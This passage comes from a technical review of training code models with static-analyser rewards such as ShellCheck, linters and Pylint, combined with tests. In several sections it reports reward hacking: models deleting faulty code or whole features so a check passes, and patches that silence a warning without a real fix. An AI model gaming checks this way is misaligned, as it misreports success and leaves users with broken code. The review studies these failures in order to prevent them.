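The reinforcement-only figures above, 43.21% and 26.26%, come from the paper's table, but its commentary attributes them to the model trained on worked examples alone. If the commentary is right and the table's two rows are swapped, reinforcement alone achieved 54.46% and 53.07%, a large improvement. That would also remove an oddity in the table, where adding pre-training to the worked examples makes multi-line scripts less clean. The gain from adding reinforcement to the other two stages is the same either way.

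### How much the functional tests can confirm

Because ShellCheck also selected the worked examples and supplied half of the maximum reward, the high share of clean scripts shows only that the model learned to pass ShellCheck's checks on new tasks. Judging whether the scripts are any better requires the functional tests.

The models score almost the same on those tests. BashCoder-R1 passes 719 of 773 single-line tasks (93.01%), and several other models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, have the same score. Of the 179 multi-line tasks, the original Qwen model passes 163 and BashCoder-R1 passes 168. The number of clean scripts for these multi-line tasks rose from 22 to 142 during the same training.

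One benign explanation is that the original scripts already worked on ordinary inputs and ShellCheck's warnings concern inputs the tests don't cover. In one of the paper's case studies, a script by DeepSeek-V3.2 that counts lines by file type passes its functional test, and its only warning is for using `read` without `-r`. In that case, the reward trains the model to take a useful precaution that the tests cannot measure.

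The tests may also be too lenient. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, wrote only 45 multi-line scripts that parse, yet 65 of its scripts passed the functional tests, so at least 20 passed without parsing. Bash runs a script piece by piece, so a script can do useful work before it reaches a syntax error, but it would be surprising if so many completed the whole task that way.

BashCoder-R1's own multi-line results have the same problem. Of its 179 scripts, 142 were clean, 168 passed the functional tests and 131 met both criteria. It follows that all 37 scripts that were not clean passed the tests, including 9 that `bash -n` had rejected. The 11 scripts that failed the tests were all clean.

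ShellCheck's verdict seems more useful for single-line scripts, where about 94% of clean scripts passed the functional tests, compared with 74% of the others. On the longer scripts, where a model has the most room to change or omit something, the verdict did not predict functional success.

Yu and colleagues had a language model revise each failing test. This tends to produce tests that are easy to pass, and their manual review may not have corrected the problem. Such tests would still catch a model that had learned to write `exit 0`, but they might well miss a script that skips one of several steps.

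Yu and colleagues also asked six experts to rate the reasoning that accompanies the scripts, without telling them which model had written it. The experts rated BashCoder-R1's reasoning good or excellent for robustness in 128 of 150 cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2's in a little over half. These ratings don't depend on ShellCheck, but they cover only the reasoning, not how the scripts behave. The six experts had also revised the reasoning in the training examples, so they may have preferred a style they had helped to create.

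The other case study credits BashCoder-R1 with proper quoting and faults DeepSeek-V3.2 for leaving `$grep_opts` unquoted, although quoting is the wrong fix when such a variable holds several options. DeepSeek's script failed its functional test because it used a variable it never defined, not because of the missing quotes.

### A shell-script model trained without ShellCheck

Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPer*, trained a model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, on the narrower task of writing shell scripts that install everything a Python project needs, and graded it by running the scripts. A script succeeded if it finished without an error and Pyright, a static analyser for Python, then found no missing imports in the project. Pyright checked the state the script left the machine in, which is much closer to a functional test than ShellCheck's analysis of the script's text.

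Running every script during training would have required a separate container (an isolated copy of a system) for each one, so Kovrigin and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, predict the outcome. An empty script scored −1, whereas BashCoder-R1's reward had no explicit penalty for writing nothing. A script that GPT-4.1 expected to fail scored 0. Any other script scored 1 minus 0.01 for each missing import GPT-4.1 expected, with a minimum of 0.

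The original model succeeded on an average of 2.6 of 329 projects. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 11.8, training on a larger model's scripts alone raised it to 13.0, and combining the two raised it to 19. About two thirds of these projects had also been training tasks, but on a separate set of 420 projects, the number solved within five attempts rose from 32 to 103. The combination also worked best for BashCoder-R1, and here the gain was measured by running the scripts.

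Before designing the reward, Kovrigin and colleagues studied why GPT-4o's scripts failed on 40 projects. Incorrect syntax, which ShellCheck could often have caught, was a problem in 10%. The most common problem, found in 25%, was that the script failed to install a package that the project's code used but its configuration files didn't mention. ShellCheck reads only the script, so a reward based on it could not have penalized this failure.

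### Repairing another model's code

Fu and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model to correct programs written by a large language model. A static validator checks each program the large model writes. If the validator finds no errors, the program goes to the user unchanged. Otherwise the smaller model receives the user's request, the faulty program and the validator's error messages, and writes a corrected version. The large model needs no further training, and the smaller one takes little compute to train.

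Fu and colleagues tried this on Bash, SQL, the theorem-proving language Lean, and Ansible, a tool that configures computers from files called playbooks. For Bash, they used ShellCheck as the validator but counted only syntax errors. An unquoted variable, as in `rm $file`, therefore counted as valid, and the warnings that matter most for shell scripts were not used in training.

For each language, they chose 20 requests with correct solutions, then had five coding models write several programs for each request. This gave them 349 training examples for Bash, with varied mistakes but only 20 different tasks.

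The reward also compares each repair with the correct solution. For Bash, a program splits both into individual commands, checks whether each option in the correct solution appears in the repair with the same value, and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. This penalises a repair that deletes the faulty part, which a validator alone cannot do, but it also penalises a correct repair that uses different commands.

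The weights of the two parts change during training:

reward = (1 − *p*) × (1 if the repair is valid, otherwise 0) + *p* × (similarity to the correct solution)

Here *p* is the share of repairs in the current batch that pass the validator. Validity has more weight when few repairs pass, and the weight shifts to similarity as the model improves.

Fu and colleagues add that *p* is "clamped at 0.5 to avoid overemphasizing syntactic correctness", without saying whether 0.5 is a minimum or a maximum. The choice can change which repair earns the higher reward. For example, if 90% of a batch is valid, a valid repair with a similarity of 0.4 may be compared with an invalid one with a similarity of 0.6. If 0.5 is a minimum, *p* stays at 0.9, and the valid repair earns 0.46 while the invalid one earns 0.54. If 0.5 is a maximum, *p* drops to 0.5, and the valid repair earns 0.70 while the invalid one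 earns 0.30.

A minimum fits the stated purpose of avoiding overemphasis on validity, because it stops validity from ever counting for more than half. With a maximum, validity would always count for at least half. But a minimum also never lets training put validity first, as the rest of the description implies it should at the start. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code.

### Bash was nearly free of syntax errors already

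The Bash results provide little evidence about ShellCheck as a reward, because there was almost nothing to repair. On the test set of 585 single-line commands, between 98.46% and 100% of the large models' commands already passed the validator, so the worst of these models produced only nine invalid ones.

An earlier version of the paper includes some weaker models, and the gains from repair are still small. Repair raised the share of valid commands from 97.09% to 99.32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model, a gain of 13 commands. For StarCoder2 7B, the share rose from 99.32% to 100%, a gain of four. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's commands were all valid before repair.

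The commands' similarity to the correct solutions hardly changed either. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it rose from 0.4975 to 0.5012 with repair, while ordinary supervised training of the large model raised it to 0.5503. Most of the commands' flaws were evidently not syntax errors, and a repair model that receives only commands with syntax errors cannot correct the rest.

If *p* has a minimum of 0.5, ShellCheck may also have had little influence on the Bash training. Once 98% of a batch passes, validity counts for only 2% of the reward, and the model learns almost entirely from the correct solutions.

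### Validity alone and similarity alone

The repair model had much more to fix in Ansible, where only 19.63% of the playbooks that Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote passed the validator. The validator, Astrogator, checks types, variables and arguments as well as syntax. Fu and colleagues trained the repair model with the combined reward and with each of its parts separately.

| Reward for the repair model | Playbooks passing the validator | Similarity to the correct solution |
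|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.63% | 0.2006 |
| Validator and similarity | 94.30% | 0.3455 |
| Validator only | 98.99% | 0.2062 |
| Similarity only | 22.48% | 0.4047 |

When rewarded only for passing the validator, the model made nearly every playbook valid but brought them almost no closer to the correct solutions. A team that measured only the pass rate would have chosen this version. When rewarded only for similarity, the model came closest to the correct solutions but left more than three quarters of the playbooks invalid. With the combined reward, validity was less than five points lower than with the validator alone, and most of the gain in similarity remained. The same pattern appeared with playbooks written by another small model, LLaMA-3.2 1B.

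This is the most direct evidence from either system that a static check needs a second signal beside it. The experiment concerns Ansible, and Fu and colleagues trained on both measures in the table. It therefore shows that each reward improved only what it rewarded, but it doesn't show how many repaired playbooks would have worked.

They also used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write playbooks from scratch, but only 48.83% of its output was valid. They suggest that small models may be unable to write whole programs. Correcting a draft using its error messages is easier, so small models may do better at repair.

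### Whether similarity can replace tests

Fu and colleagues checked their similarity score against real tests for SQL and Ansible. For Ansible, they treated a score of at least 0.8 as a prediction that the playbook works, and their predictions matched the test results for 84.2% of 1,260 playbooks. Predicting failure every time would have been only slightly less accurate, at 81.6%, because 1,028 of the playbooks failed their tests.

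Only 89 of the 232 playbooks that passed their tests scored at least 0.8, since many used a different approach from the correct solution. Conversely, 56 of the 145 playbooks that scored at least 0.8 failed their tests. Used as a reward, the score would therefore discourage many good repairs and sometimes encourage a bad one. It is still somewhat informative, since about 55% of playbooks that scored 0.6 or more passed their tests, compared with about 6% of those that scored lower. Fu and colleagues did not make this comparison for Bash.

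They also give three examples of repairs that made an Ansible playbook worse. The first playbook was meant to edit a system file, update the list of available packages and install a download tool, but after the repair it only edited the file. The second was meant to create a group, a user and a private directory, but the repaired version only added a line to the file that lists groups. The repaired version of the third still installed Docker, a program for running containers, but no longer started it.

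Astrogator supports only part of the Ansible language, which may have encouraged such deletions. If it rejects a working task because it doesn't support the construction, the model can make the playbook valid by removing the task. The similarity score should then fall, but a playbook that keeps one task out of three still receives the full reward for validity.

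## Rewarding the removal of one reported warning

BashCoder-R1's reward depends on every rule that ShellCheck applies to a script, but a narrower reward can depend on a single warning. The analyser reports the warning, the model writes a patch, and the training program applies the patch and reruns the analyser. The model earns the reward if that warning is gone. This is a fail-to-pass check that uses an analyser instead of a test. ByteDance trained a model this way to repair Go code, and more than 5,000 of its engineers have used the resulting system.

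### One warning at a time

When each task targets one warning, the model gets credit for each repair without having to clear the whole file, and a team can set tasks from SC2115 while leaving out SC2034. The repair proposed for Bitcoin Core's signature check cleared SC2086 but introduced an unused-variable warning. It would have lost the ShellCheck half of its score under the reward that Yu and colleagues used, but would have received full marks from a check on SC2086 alone.

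The drawback is that a patch can earn the full reward for clearing one warning even if it causes a more serious one under another rule, unless the reward also subtracts points for new warnings.

The training program also has to recognise the warning after the patch has moved lines. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) matches warnings by rule and message text and ignores line numbers. ShellCheck prints the same message for every SC2086 warning, so a program that used this method would have to count them. If a script had two unquoted variables and the model quoted the wrong one, the patch would then still pass.

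A missing warning is also weak evidence of a repair. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, an experiment without any training, Wynter (2026) planted rule violations in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked three Claude models to repair them. A commercial checker from Wynter's own company gave the models the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. The checker normally also flags when a model deletes a file that the change had added. With that check turned off, the small, medium and large models removed the violations by deleting the new feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs, respectively. All of those runs would have counted as successes under a fail-to-pass reward.

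### How BitsAI-Fix repairs a warning

*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's system, which works on merge requests (changes that developers submit for review) after a linter has scanned them.

For each warning, the system uses the tree-sitter parser to find the function that contains the flagged line. It adds the definitions of everything the function directly refers to, and passes this code to the model with the linter's message. The model outputs search-and-replace blocks, each containing the lines to find and their replacements. A block still works if other edits have shifted the line numbers, and the model doesn't have to write out unchanged code.

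The system then applies the patch and runs the linter again. If the warning is still there, the model can retry up to three times. Developers see only patches that pass, and they must accept a patch before it enters the code. Li and colleagues chose this fixed sequence over an agent because an agent would have been too slow and expensive for so many warnings. The linter also reports where the fault is, so an agent's main advantage, finding the fault, matters less.

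### Samples cut down to the smallest code that compiles

Every attempted patch must be compiled and linted during training, and building a whole ByteDance project each time would have taken too long. Li and colleagues therefore reduced each sample to the flagged code and what it needs to compile. They used tree-sitter to extract the parts that came from the same project, and had a language model write stand-ins for outside packages. They then ran the linter on the reduced code and kept the sample only if it compiled and still produced the original warning. A stand-in may differ from the real package, so a patch that compiles in training could still fail in the project.

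DeepSeek-R1 then tried to repair each sample eight times, and Li and colleagues discarded the samples it repaired every time. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of equally good answers. But DeepSeek-R1 is stronger than the model they were training, so some samples it repaired only occasionally may have been too hard for the smaller model.

About 16,000 of the 20,000 training samples came from this process. The other 4,000 came from developers who had used the system, and each included a fix that a developer had accepted. Together, the samples covered 198 linter rules.

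### The reward and a worked example

The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.3 × (the code compiles) + 0.7 × (correctness) − 0.1 × (number of bad blocks)

Correctness counts only if the code compiles. For a reduced sample, it is 1 if the warning is gone and 0 otherwise. For a sample with a developer's fix, it is the similarity between the model's patch and the developer's, from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues measure similarity with an F-score, which falls when the model makes changes the developer didn't or omits changes the developer made. A block is bad if it has the wrong format or can't be applied. Li and colleagues expect one block per warning, so they count any extra blocks as redundant.

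Suppose a Go program reads a setting with `port := cfg["port"].(int)`. The `.(int)` asserts that the stored value is an integer, and the program crashes if it isn't. The linter warns about the unchecked assertion, and the model writes five patches for a reduced sample.

| Patch | Compiles | Warning gone | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks the type and returns an error if it is wrong | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +0.87 |
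| B: does the same, and rewords a log message in a second block | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | +0.63 |
| C: writes `port, _ :=`, which discards the result of the check | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +0.87 |
| D: only adds a comment | Yes | No | 0.3 | −0.82 |
| E: stores the result of the check and never uses it | No | Not checked | 0 | −1.55 |

E fails because Go's compiler rejects unused variables. C earns the same reward as A if the linter accepts a discarded result, as some do. But if the setting holds text instead of an integer, C sets the port to 0 and the program keeps running, which may be harder to diagnose than a crash.

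Comparing each patch with a developer's fix would separate the two. If the developer had written A, and C had a similarity of 0.6 to it, C would earn 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. But a correct repair that took a different approach would also lose points, as it does under SLMFix's similarity score. The reward for these samples doesn't depend on the linter, so a patch that closely resembled the developer's could score well even if it left the warning in place.

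### Results on 2,271 samples

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely available model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on 2,271 samples covering the same 198 rules. In the table, a patch is redundant if it has more blocks than the code has warnings.

| Model | "Accuracy" | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 53.76% | 10.00% |
| After supervised training | 65.48% | 9.25% |
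| After reinforcement learning | 84.68% | 1.72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.23% | 12.15% |
| Doubao 1.6 Thinking | 69.70% | 20.83% |

"Accuracy" here is the share of patches that compile and pass the linter scan for the original warning, so patch C counts as accurate. Reinforcement learning raised the number of such patches from 1,221 to 1,923 and put a mid-sized model ahead of two much stronger general-purpose ones. But the model was trained on almost exactly what the test measures, and the other models were not. Some of the gain may also come from learning to write blocks that the system can apply. The test used the same rules as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the model would handle a new rule.

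Even so, this is much more direct evidence about repair than BashCoder-R1 provides.

### Penalising extra edits

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the reward. The pass/fail version gave 1 point for a repaired sample and 0 for anything else. The graded version gave 0.3 for code that compiled and 1 for a full repair. The third version subtracted 0.1 from the graded reward for each redundant block.

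| Reward | "Accuracy" | Redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 82.78% | 6.21% |
| Graded | 84.02% | 7.62% |
| Graded, with penalty | 84.68% | 1.72% |

The reward for compiling made little difference to accuracy. The gap between the first two versions is 28 samples out of 2,271, and the gap between the last two is 15, which could easily be chance. The penalty had a much clearer effect on redundancy, which fell from 173 samples to 39.

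GRPO helps explain why such a small penalty works so well. If all eight patches in a group clear the warning but one has a redundant block, the rewards are seven scores of 1.0 and one of 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the patch with the redundant block gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as a single failure among eight would get under a pass/fail reward. As the model improves and more groups look like this, the penalty has more influence on what it learns.

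The penalty depends on the number of blocks, not their size. A model can therefore rewrite an entire function in one block without penalty, while a good repair that needs edits in several places loses points. With ShellCheck, this would make the problem with `grep $grep_opts` worse. The broken repair fits in one block and would earn 1.0, while the correct one would earn 0.8 if the model wrote it as three blocks.

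Counting changed lines would at least detect the rewritten function. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found that GRPO with a reward for correctness alone led models to make increasingly large edits. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to repair Python code and counted a repair as precise if it passed the tests and changed no more than the reference solution did. Training with the correctness-only reward raised the share of correct repairs from 86.28% to 89.82% but lowered the share of precise ones from 60.67% to 47.44%.

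Ke and colleagues then added a penalty based on the number of changed lines. It applies only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the repairs in the group are correct, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid editing before it can repair anything. With this penalty, 91.19% of repairs were correct and 81.62% were precise. The correct array repair would still be penalized more than adding quotes, but that broken repair would get no reward if the reward included a test, as it did for Ke and colleagues.

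### Drift towards patches that pass the scan

Li and colleagues found that the model tended to produce changes that satisfied the compiler and the linter instead of correct repairs, and that this limited what training could achieve. Their reduced samples had no unit tests, whereas Yao and colleagues had combined unit tests with their analyser. To address the problem, ByteDance released the system to a small group of developers, collected the fixes they accepted, and added those to the training data.

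The accuracy figures come from the same two tools, so they can't show whether this worked. The best evidence comes from senior engineers who reviewed repairs from production. During the weeks when Li and colleagues retrained the model on developers' fixes, before the full release in May 2025, the share of repairs the engineers judged correct rose from 73.70% to 84.80%. Li and colleagues don't compare this with a model trained for as long without those fixes, so the improvement may have other causes too.

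These ratings also suggest how many bad patches the linter misses. Developers see only patches that have passed the linter, so if the engineers rated those patches, about a quarter were wrong at the start and 15% at the end. The final rating is almost identical to the 84.68% in the test, but the two figures measure different things.

Adoption was also hard to measure. ByteDance first counted clicks on an "Adopt" button, but most developers preferred to make the change in their own editor. Li and colleagues therefore counted a model's patch as adopted only if the code the developer eventually submitted contained the whole patch. This method misses developers who used part of a suggestion, but it includes some who would have written the same obvious fix anyway. By this measure, developers adopted fixes for more than 12,000 warnings, and about 1,000 developers adopted at least one fix in a typical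 week. These totals don't give an acceptance rate without the number of suggestions developers saw.

One patch addressed a possible integer overflow, where a number is too large for the type that stores it. The code read an image's width as an ordinary integer and later converted it to a smaller type. The model reasonably switched to a function that checks the size, but it also reworded an error message and made the function return early if it couldn't read the width. The developer considered these other changes unnecessary and rejected the patch. The changes were all within a few lines of each other, so a single block could have contained them without any penalty. Li and colleagues responded by restricting edits to the places that the warning concerned.

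### Adding an AI judge

A second language model can also judge repairs to detect bad ones. Fu, Cao and Cai (2026) did this in *CoCoder_Repair* for the car industry, where code often has to follow the MISRA rules for C and C++. They chose the rules that real projects broke most often and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, first on examples and then with GRPO, using a reward that included scores from a model (AI feedback). They defined measures for how often their model recognised violations, repaired them, and gave wrong guidance. They report in the abstract, without figures, that it far exceeded other models of its size and surpassed larger flagship models.

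*CCrepairBench* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a similar combination, though for C++ compiler errors instead of linter warnings. A judge sorted each repair into one of four classes: a genuine fix, a deletion of the faulty code, an excessive change, or a failure. A genuine fix earned 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it compiled, and everything else earned nothing. Training with this reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of genuine fixes from 49.9% to 70.8%.

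When the judge's verdict did not count toward the reward, 97.0% of the repaired programs compiled but only 0.9% of the repairs were genuine. In 96% of the successful compilations, the model had deleted the faulty code. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for script repair, also lists deleting most or all of a script as a reward hack, and recommends inspecting the output of intermediate versions by hand.

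Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of five experts on 100 repairs. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.602, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.592, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing would score about 0.25. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single expert, but the experts often disagreed. The judge also supplied both the reward and the 70.8% figure, so some of that improvement may come from the model learning what the judge accepts.

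## Comparing and combining analyser rewards with tests

Tests and analysers miss different faults. A test checks code only on the inputs it uses, so a script that runs `rm $file` will pass a suite whose file names contain no spaces. ShellCheck reports the missing quotes, but it accepts the broken repair `grep "$grep_opts"`, which a test with two options would catch.

A reward that uses both analysers and tests should therefore do better than one that uses either alone. The evidence for this comes from code generation, where a model writes a program from a description, not from code repair.

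### REAL's detectors and tests

REAL (Yao et al., NeurIPS 2025) trains models to write better Python by scoring each program with a static analyser and unit tests.

For security, they wrote detectors for 18 types of weakness. One is SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text into a database query, allowing the user to insert commands. The detector first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes values easier to trace. It then looks for a path from a source, such as user input, to a sink, such as the call that runs a query. If nothing on the path makes the input safe, the program fails the check. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which reports missing type annotations and operations on the wrong types, such as dividing a string by a number.

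The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = α × (1 if the detector finds nothing, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of unit tests passed)

A program that doesn't run scores −1. The paper's overview describes the two scores as averaged, which implies an α of 0.5. Training used PPO.

There were three datasets. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training and 164 test tasks prone to a range of security weaknesses. SafeSQL has 339 training and 85 test tasks involving database queries open to SQL injection. APPS+ has 2,038 algorithmic problems for training and 519 for testing, and MyPy checks the solutions.

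### What happened without one of the signals

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with the full reward and with each half alone. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the percentages of programs that passed the tests, passed the detector, and passed both.

| Training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
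| Worked examples | 86.6 / 51.2 / 46.3 | 81.2 / 89.4 / 72.9 | 52.6 / 86.9 / 46.6 |
| Tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| Detector only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
| Tests and detector | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

The SafeSQL column shows the most alarming result. Before training, 75 of the model's 85 programs passed the security check. After training on tests alone, 74 programs worked but only 5 were secure. Pasting the user's text into the query is a simple way to get the right rows on ordinary inputs, and the functional tests evidently did not discourage it. Security fell in the same way for the two smaller models.

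Training on the detector alone did less damage than the early experiments with empty programs would suggest. On APPS+, the share of working programs fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. The smallest model, with 500 million parameters, did collapse. Although 99.8% of its programs were clean, the share that worked dropped from 19.7% to 4.4%. A model that can already solve most of its tasks is apparently less likely to drift towards programs that do nothing. This is consistent with the results for BashCoder-R1, another 7-billion-parameter model, whose functional pass rate held up when the reward did not include tests.

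With both analyser rewards and tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored at most 2.4 points lower on functionality than with tests alone and kept nearly all the gain in quality. On SecCodePLT+, worked examples of safe code produced more working programs but far fewer secure ones. For the smallest model, worked examples also scored higher on that benchmark's combined measure, at 45.7% compared with 39.6%.

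Much of the gain on APPS+ may be less impressive than it looks, because code fails MyPy's check if even one annotation is missing, and a model can learn to annotate every function without learning much else about maintainable code.

The detector that supplied the reward also produced the quality scores. Yao and colleagues partly avoid this problem in one comparison, where they trained a model with safety tests instead of the detector. These tests run the program to check whether it behaves securely. On SecCodePLT+, the model trained with safety tests passed the functional tests on 63.4% of tasks, against 75.6% for the one trained with the detector. The functional tests don't use the detector, so the second model's higher score can't come from learning to satisfy it. The security scores were 47.0% for the model trained with safety tests and 82.9% for the one trained with the detector, but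 the detector produced those scores.

### An independent check on quality

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) tried a reward modelled on REAL's with newer models and evaluated them on measures that the reward didn't use. The task was again mostly generation. Kadam trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding only programs that passed the tests and had no warnings, and repeated every configuration three times.

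The baseline was harder to beat than the untrained model alone. It took four answers from that model, discarded those that failed the examples in the prompt, and kept the one with the fewest weighted warnings. The same procedure chose among four answers from each trained model, so any difference came from training.

Training cut the number of maintainability issues per thousand lines from 19.2 to 12.9 in the larger model and from 20.7 to 14.0 in the smaller. Readability, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, rose only slightly, from an average of 4.48 to 4.51 for the larger model and from 4.27 to 4.44 for the smaller. Kadam made eight comparisons on measures outside the reward (complexity, the readability rating and two test-based security benchmarks), and seven showed no clear difference. Correctness also showed no clear change on programming contests held after the models' training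 data ended.

So the combined reward seems to achieve its aim of producing programs that work about as often and trigger fewer warnings. It is much less certain that the programs are better in ways the analyser doesn't measure. The combined reward may still be enough for a team that wants to eliminate particular ShellCheck faults, provided it has chosen rules that matter.

### A graded quality score and human raters

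REAL's detector, like the ShellCheck part of BashCoder-R1's reward, gives no credit for removing only some of the defects. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a graded score instead. Their library combines existing Python tools, including Pylint, MyPy and the security linter Bandit, with checks they wrote themselves. Each issue adds to a total *W* according to its severity: 0.5 for info, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. The score is then:

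quality = 1 / (1 + *W*)

A program with no issues scores 1, one with a single low-severity issue scores 0.5, and one with a single critical issue scores 0.09. Every repair earns the model some credit, but most of the credit comes from the last few repairs. Removing the last low-severity issue adds 0.5 to the score, while going from twelve such issues to eleven adds less than 0.01.

Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with and without a quality component in the reward. The full reward was 0.2 for the format, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. The 200 problems came with tests, and a language model wrote starter code for them, such as a slow solution. This makes the task closer to improving existing code than REAL's was, though the starter code didn't have to contain a bug.

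| Model | Quality, without → with | Correctness, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The paper's conclusion that quality improved without any loss of correctness holds for Qwen and Llama, but not for OLMo, whose correctness fell by almost 9 points, more than a quarter of its original score.

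To check for reward hacking, they showed people unlabelled pairs of Qwen's solutions, one from each version of the model, in random order. The raters chose the solution from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is better evidence than another run of the analyser, but it is still a judgement of how code looks, because the raters only had to click on the snippet they thought was of higher quality. In the paper's example, the preferred style has type hints and no unused import, which are both visible at a glance and also rewarded by the analyser.

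### Replacing tests with Pylint

An analyser would be even more useful if it could replace tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO to write Python. Two, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps.

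The format reward was 1 if the answer contained any code, and the syntax reward was 1 if that code parsed. The similarity reward compared the program with a reference solution, and the execution reward was the share of tests passed. For static checking, they used Pylint, which gives each program an overall score from 0 to 10:

reward = Pylint score / 10

Pylint ran only on code that parsed, with the same version and rules throughout. Each model trained on 1,438 hard problems. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks.

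| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Format | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| Syntax | 0.896 | 0.841 | 0.494 | 0.665 |
| Similarity | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.689 | 0.640 |
| Pylint | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| Execution | 0.915 | 0.848 | 0.591 | 0.683 |

Tests were the best reward for Qwen and Pylint was the worst. For the other three models, Pylint did better than tests and improved on the untrained model. Running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models, while static checks added little. The diffusion models took about as long to train with either. Ouyang and colleagues recommend static checking as a far more reliable default than execution.

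The accuracy figures only weakly support that recommendation. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the changes for Qwen amount to five problems lost with Pylint and five gained with tests. Seed-Coder's improvement with Pylint is a single problem. If a reward had no effect and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time. Dream-Coder's net gain of six is a little stronger, but if it consists of seven gains and one loss, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided 7% of the time.

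This calculation also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from a single run. The additional runs in the paper's appendix suggest it is not negligible. When Qwen trained on easy problems with the format reward, which checks only that the answer contains some code, it scored 0.915. Training on the hard problems with tests as the reward gave the same score. A gain of this size evidently doesn't require a reward that measures correctness.

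Across all four models and five benchmarks, using Pylint as the reward gave higher scores than using tests in 12 cases, lower scores in 7 and the same score in one. With Pylint as the reward, Qwen's score on MBPP, another set of short tasks, rose from 0.825 to 0.862, but its score on MBPP+, which adds tests for unusual inputs, fell from 0.709 to 0.698. If that difference is real, the model was writing more programs that handle the obvious cases but fewer that also handle unusual inputs.

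With the syntax reward, DiffuCoder's score fell by 26 problems, too many to attribute to the choice of problems. It also fell below the untrained model's score after training on easy and medium problems. Rewarding this model for code that merely parses seems to harm it. The test reward also left DiffuCoder below its starting point at all three levels of difficulty, so part of Pylint's apparent advantage on this model comes from the poor results of the test reward.

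The study establishes that a Pylint reward saves time and doesn't necessarily wreck a model's ability to solve problems. Someone would have to repeat the runs with several seeds to justify dropping tests on grounds of accuracy.

### Why a weighted sum can reward broken code

REAL adds the test score to the quality score, as do Robeyns and Aitchison. This risks letting a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A gate avoids this by counting quality only if the program passes its tests.

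Suppose a model writes four versions of a shell script, and the training program runs four tests and ShellCheck on each. A summed reward gives 0.5 for a clean ShellCheck result plus 0.5 times the share of tests passed. A gated reward gives 0 if any test fails, 0.5 if all the tests pass but ShellCheck reports a problem, and 1 if all the tests pass and the script is clean.

| Script | Tests passed | Clean | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
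|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | No | 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| B | 1 of 4 | Yes | 0.625 | +0.26 | 0 | −0.90 |
| C | 4 of 4 | Yes | 1 | +1.31 | 1 | +1.51 |
| D | 0 of 4 | No | 0 | −1.49 | 0 | −0.90 |

Script A does everything the user asked but has one unquoted variable. Script B has no analyser warnings but fails three of its four tests. Training with the summed reward makes B more likely and A less likely, while training with the gated reward does the opposite.

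A smaller weight on quality would also fix this example. In general, a working script with a warning scores 1 − α, and a clean script that fails one of *N* tests scores α + (1 − α)(*N* − 1)/*N*. The working script scores higher only if α is below 1/(*N* + 1), which is 0.2 for four tests and about 0.09 for ten. The weights in these studies are far higher, as is BashCoder-R1's weight for ShellCheck.

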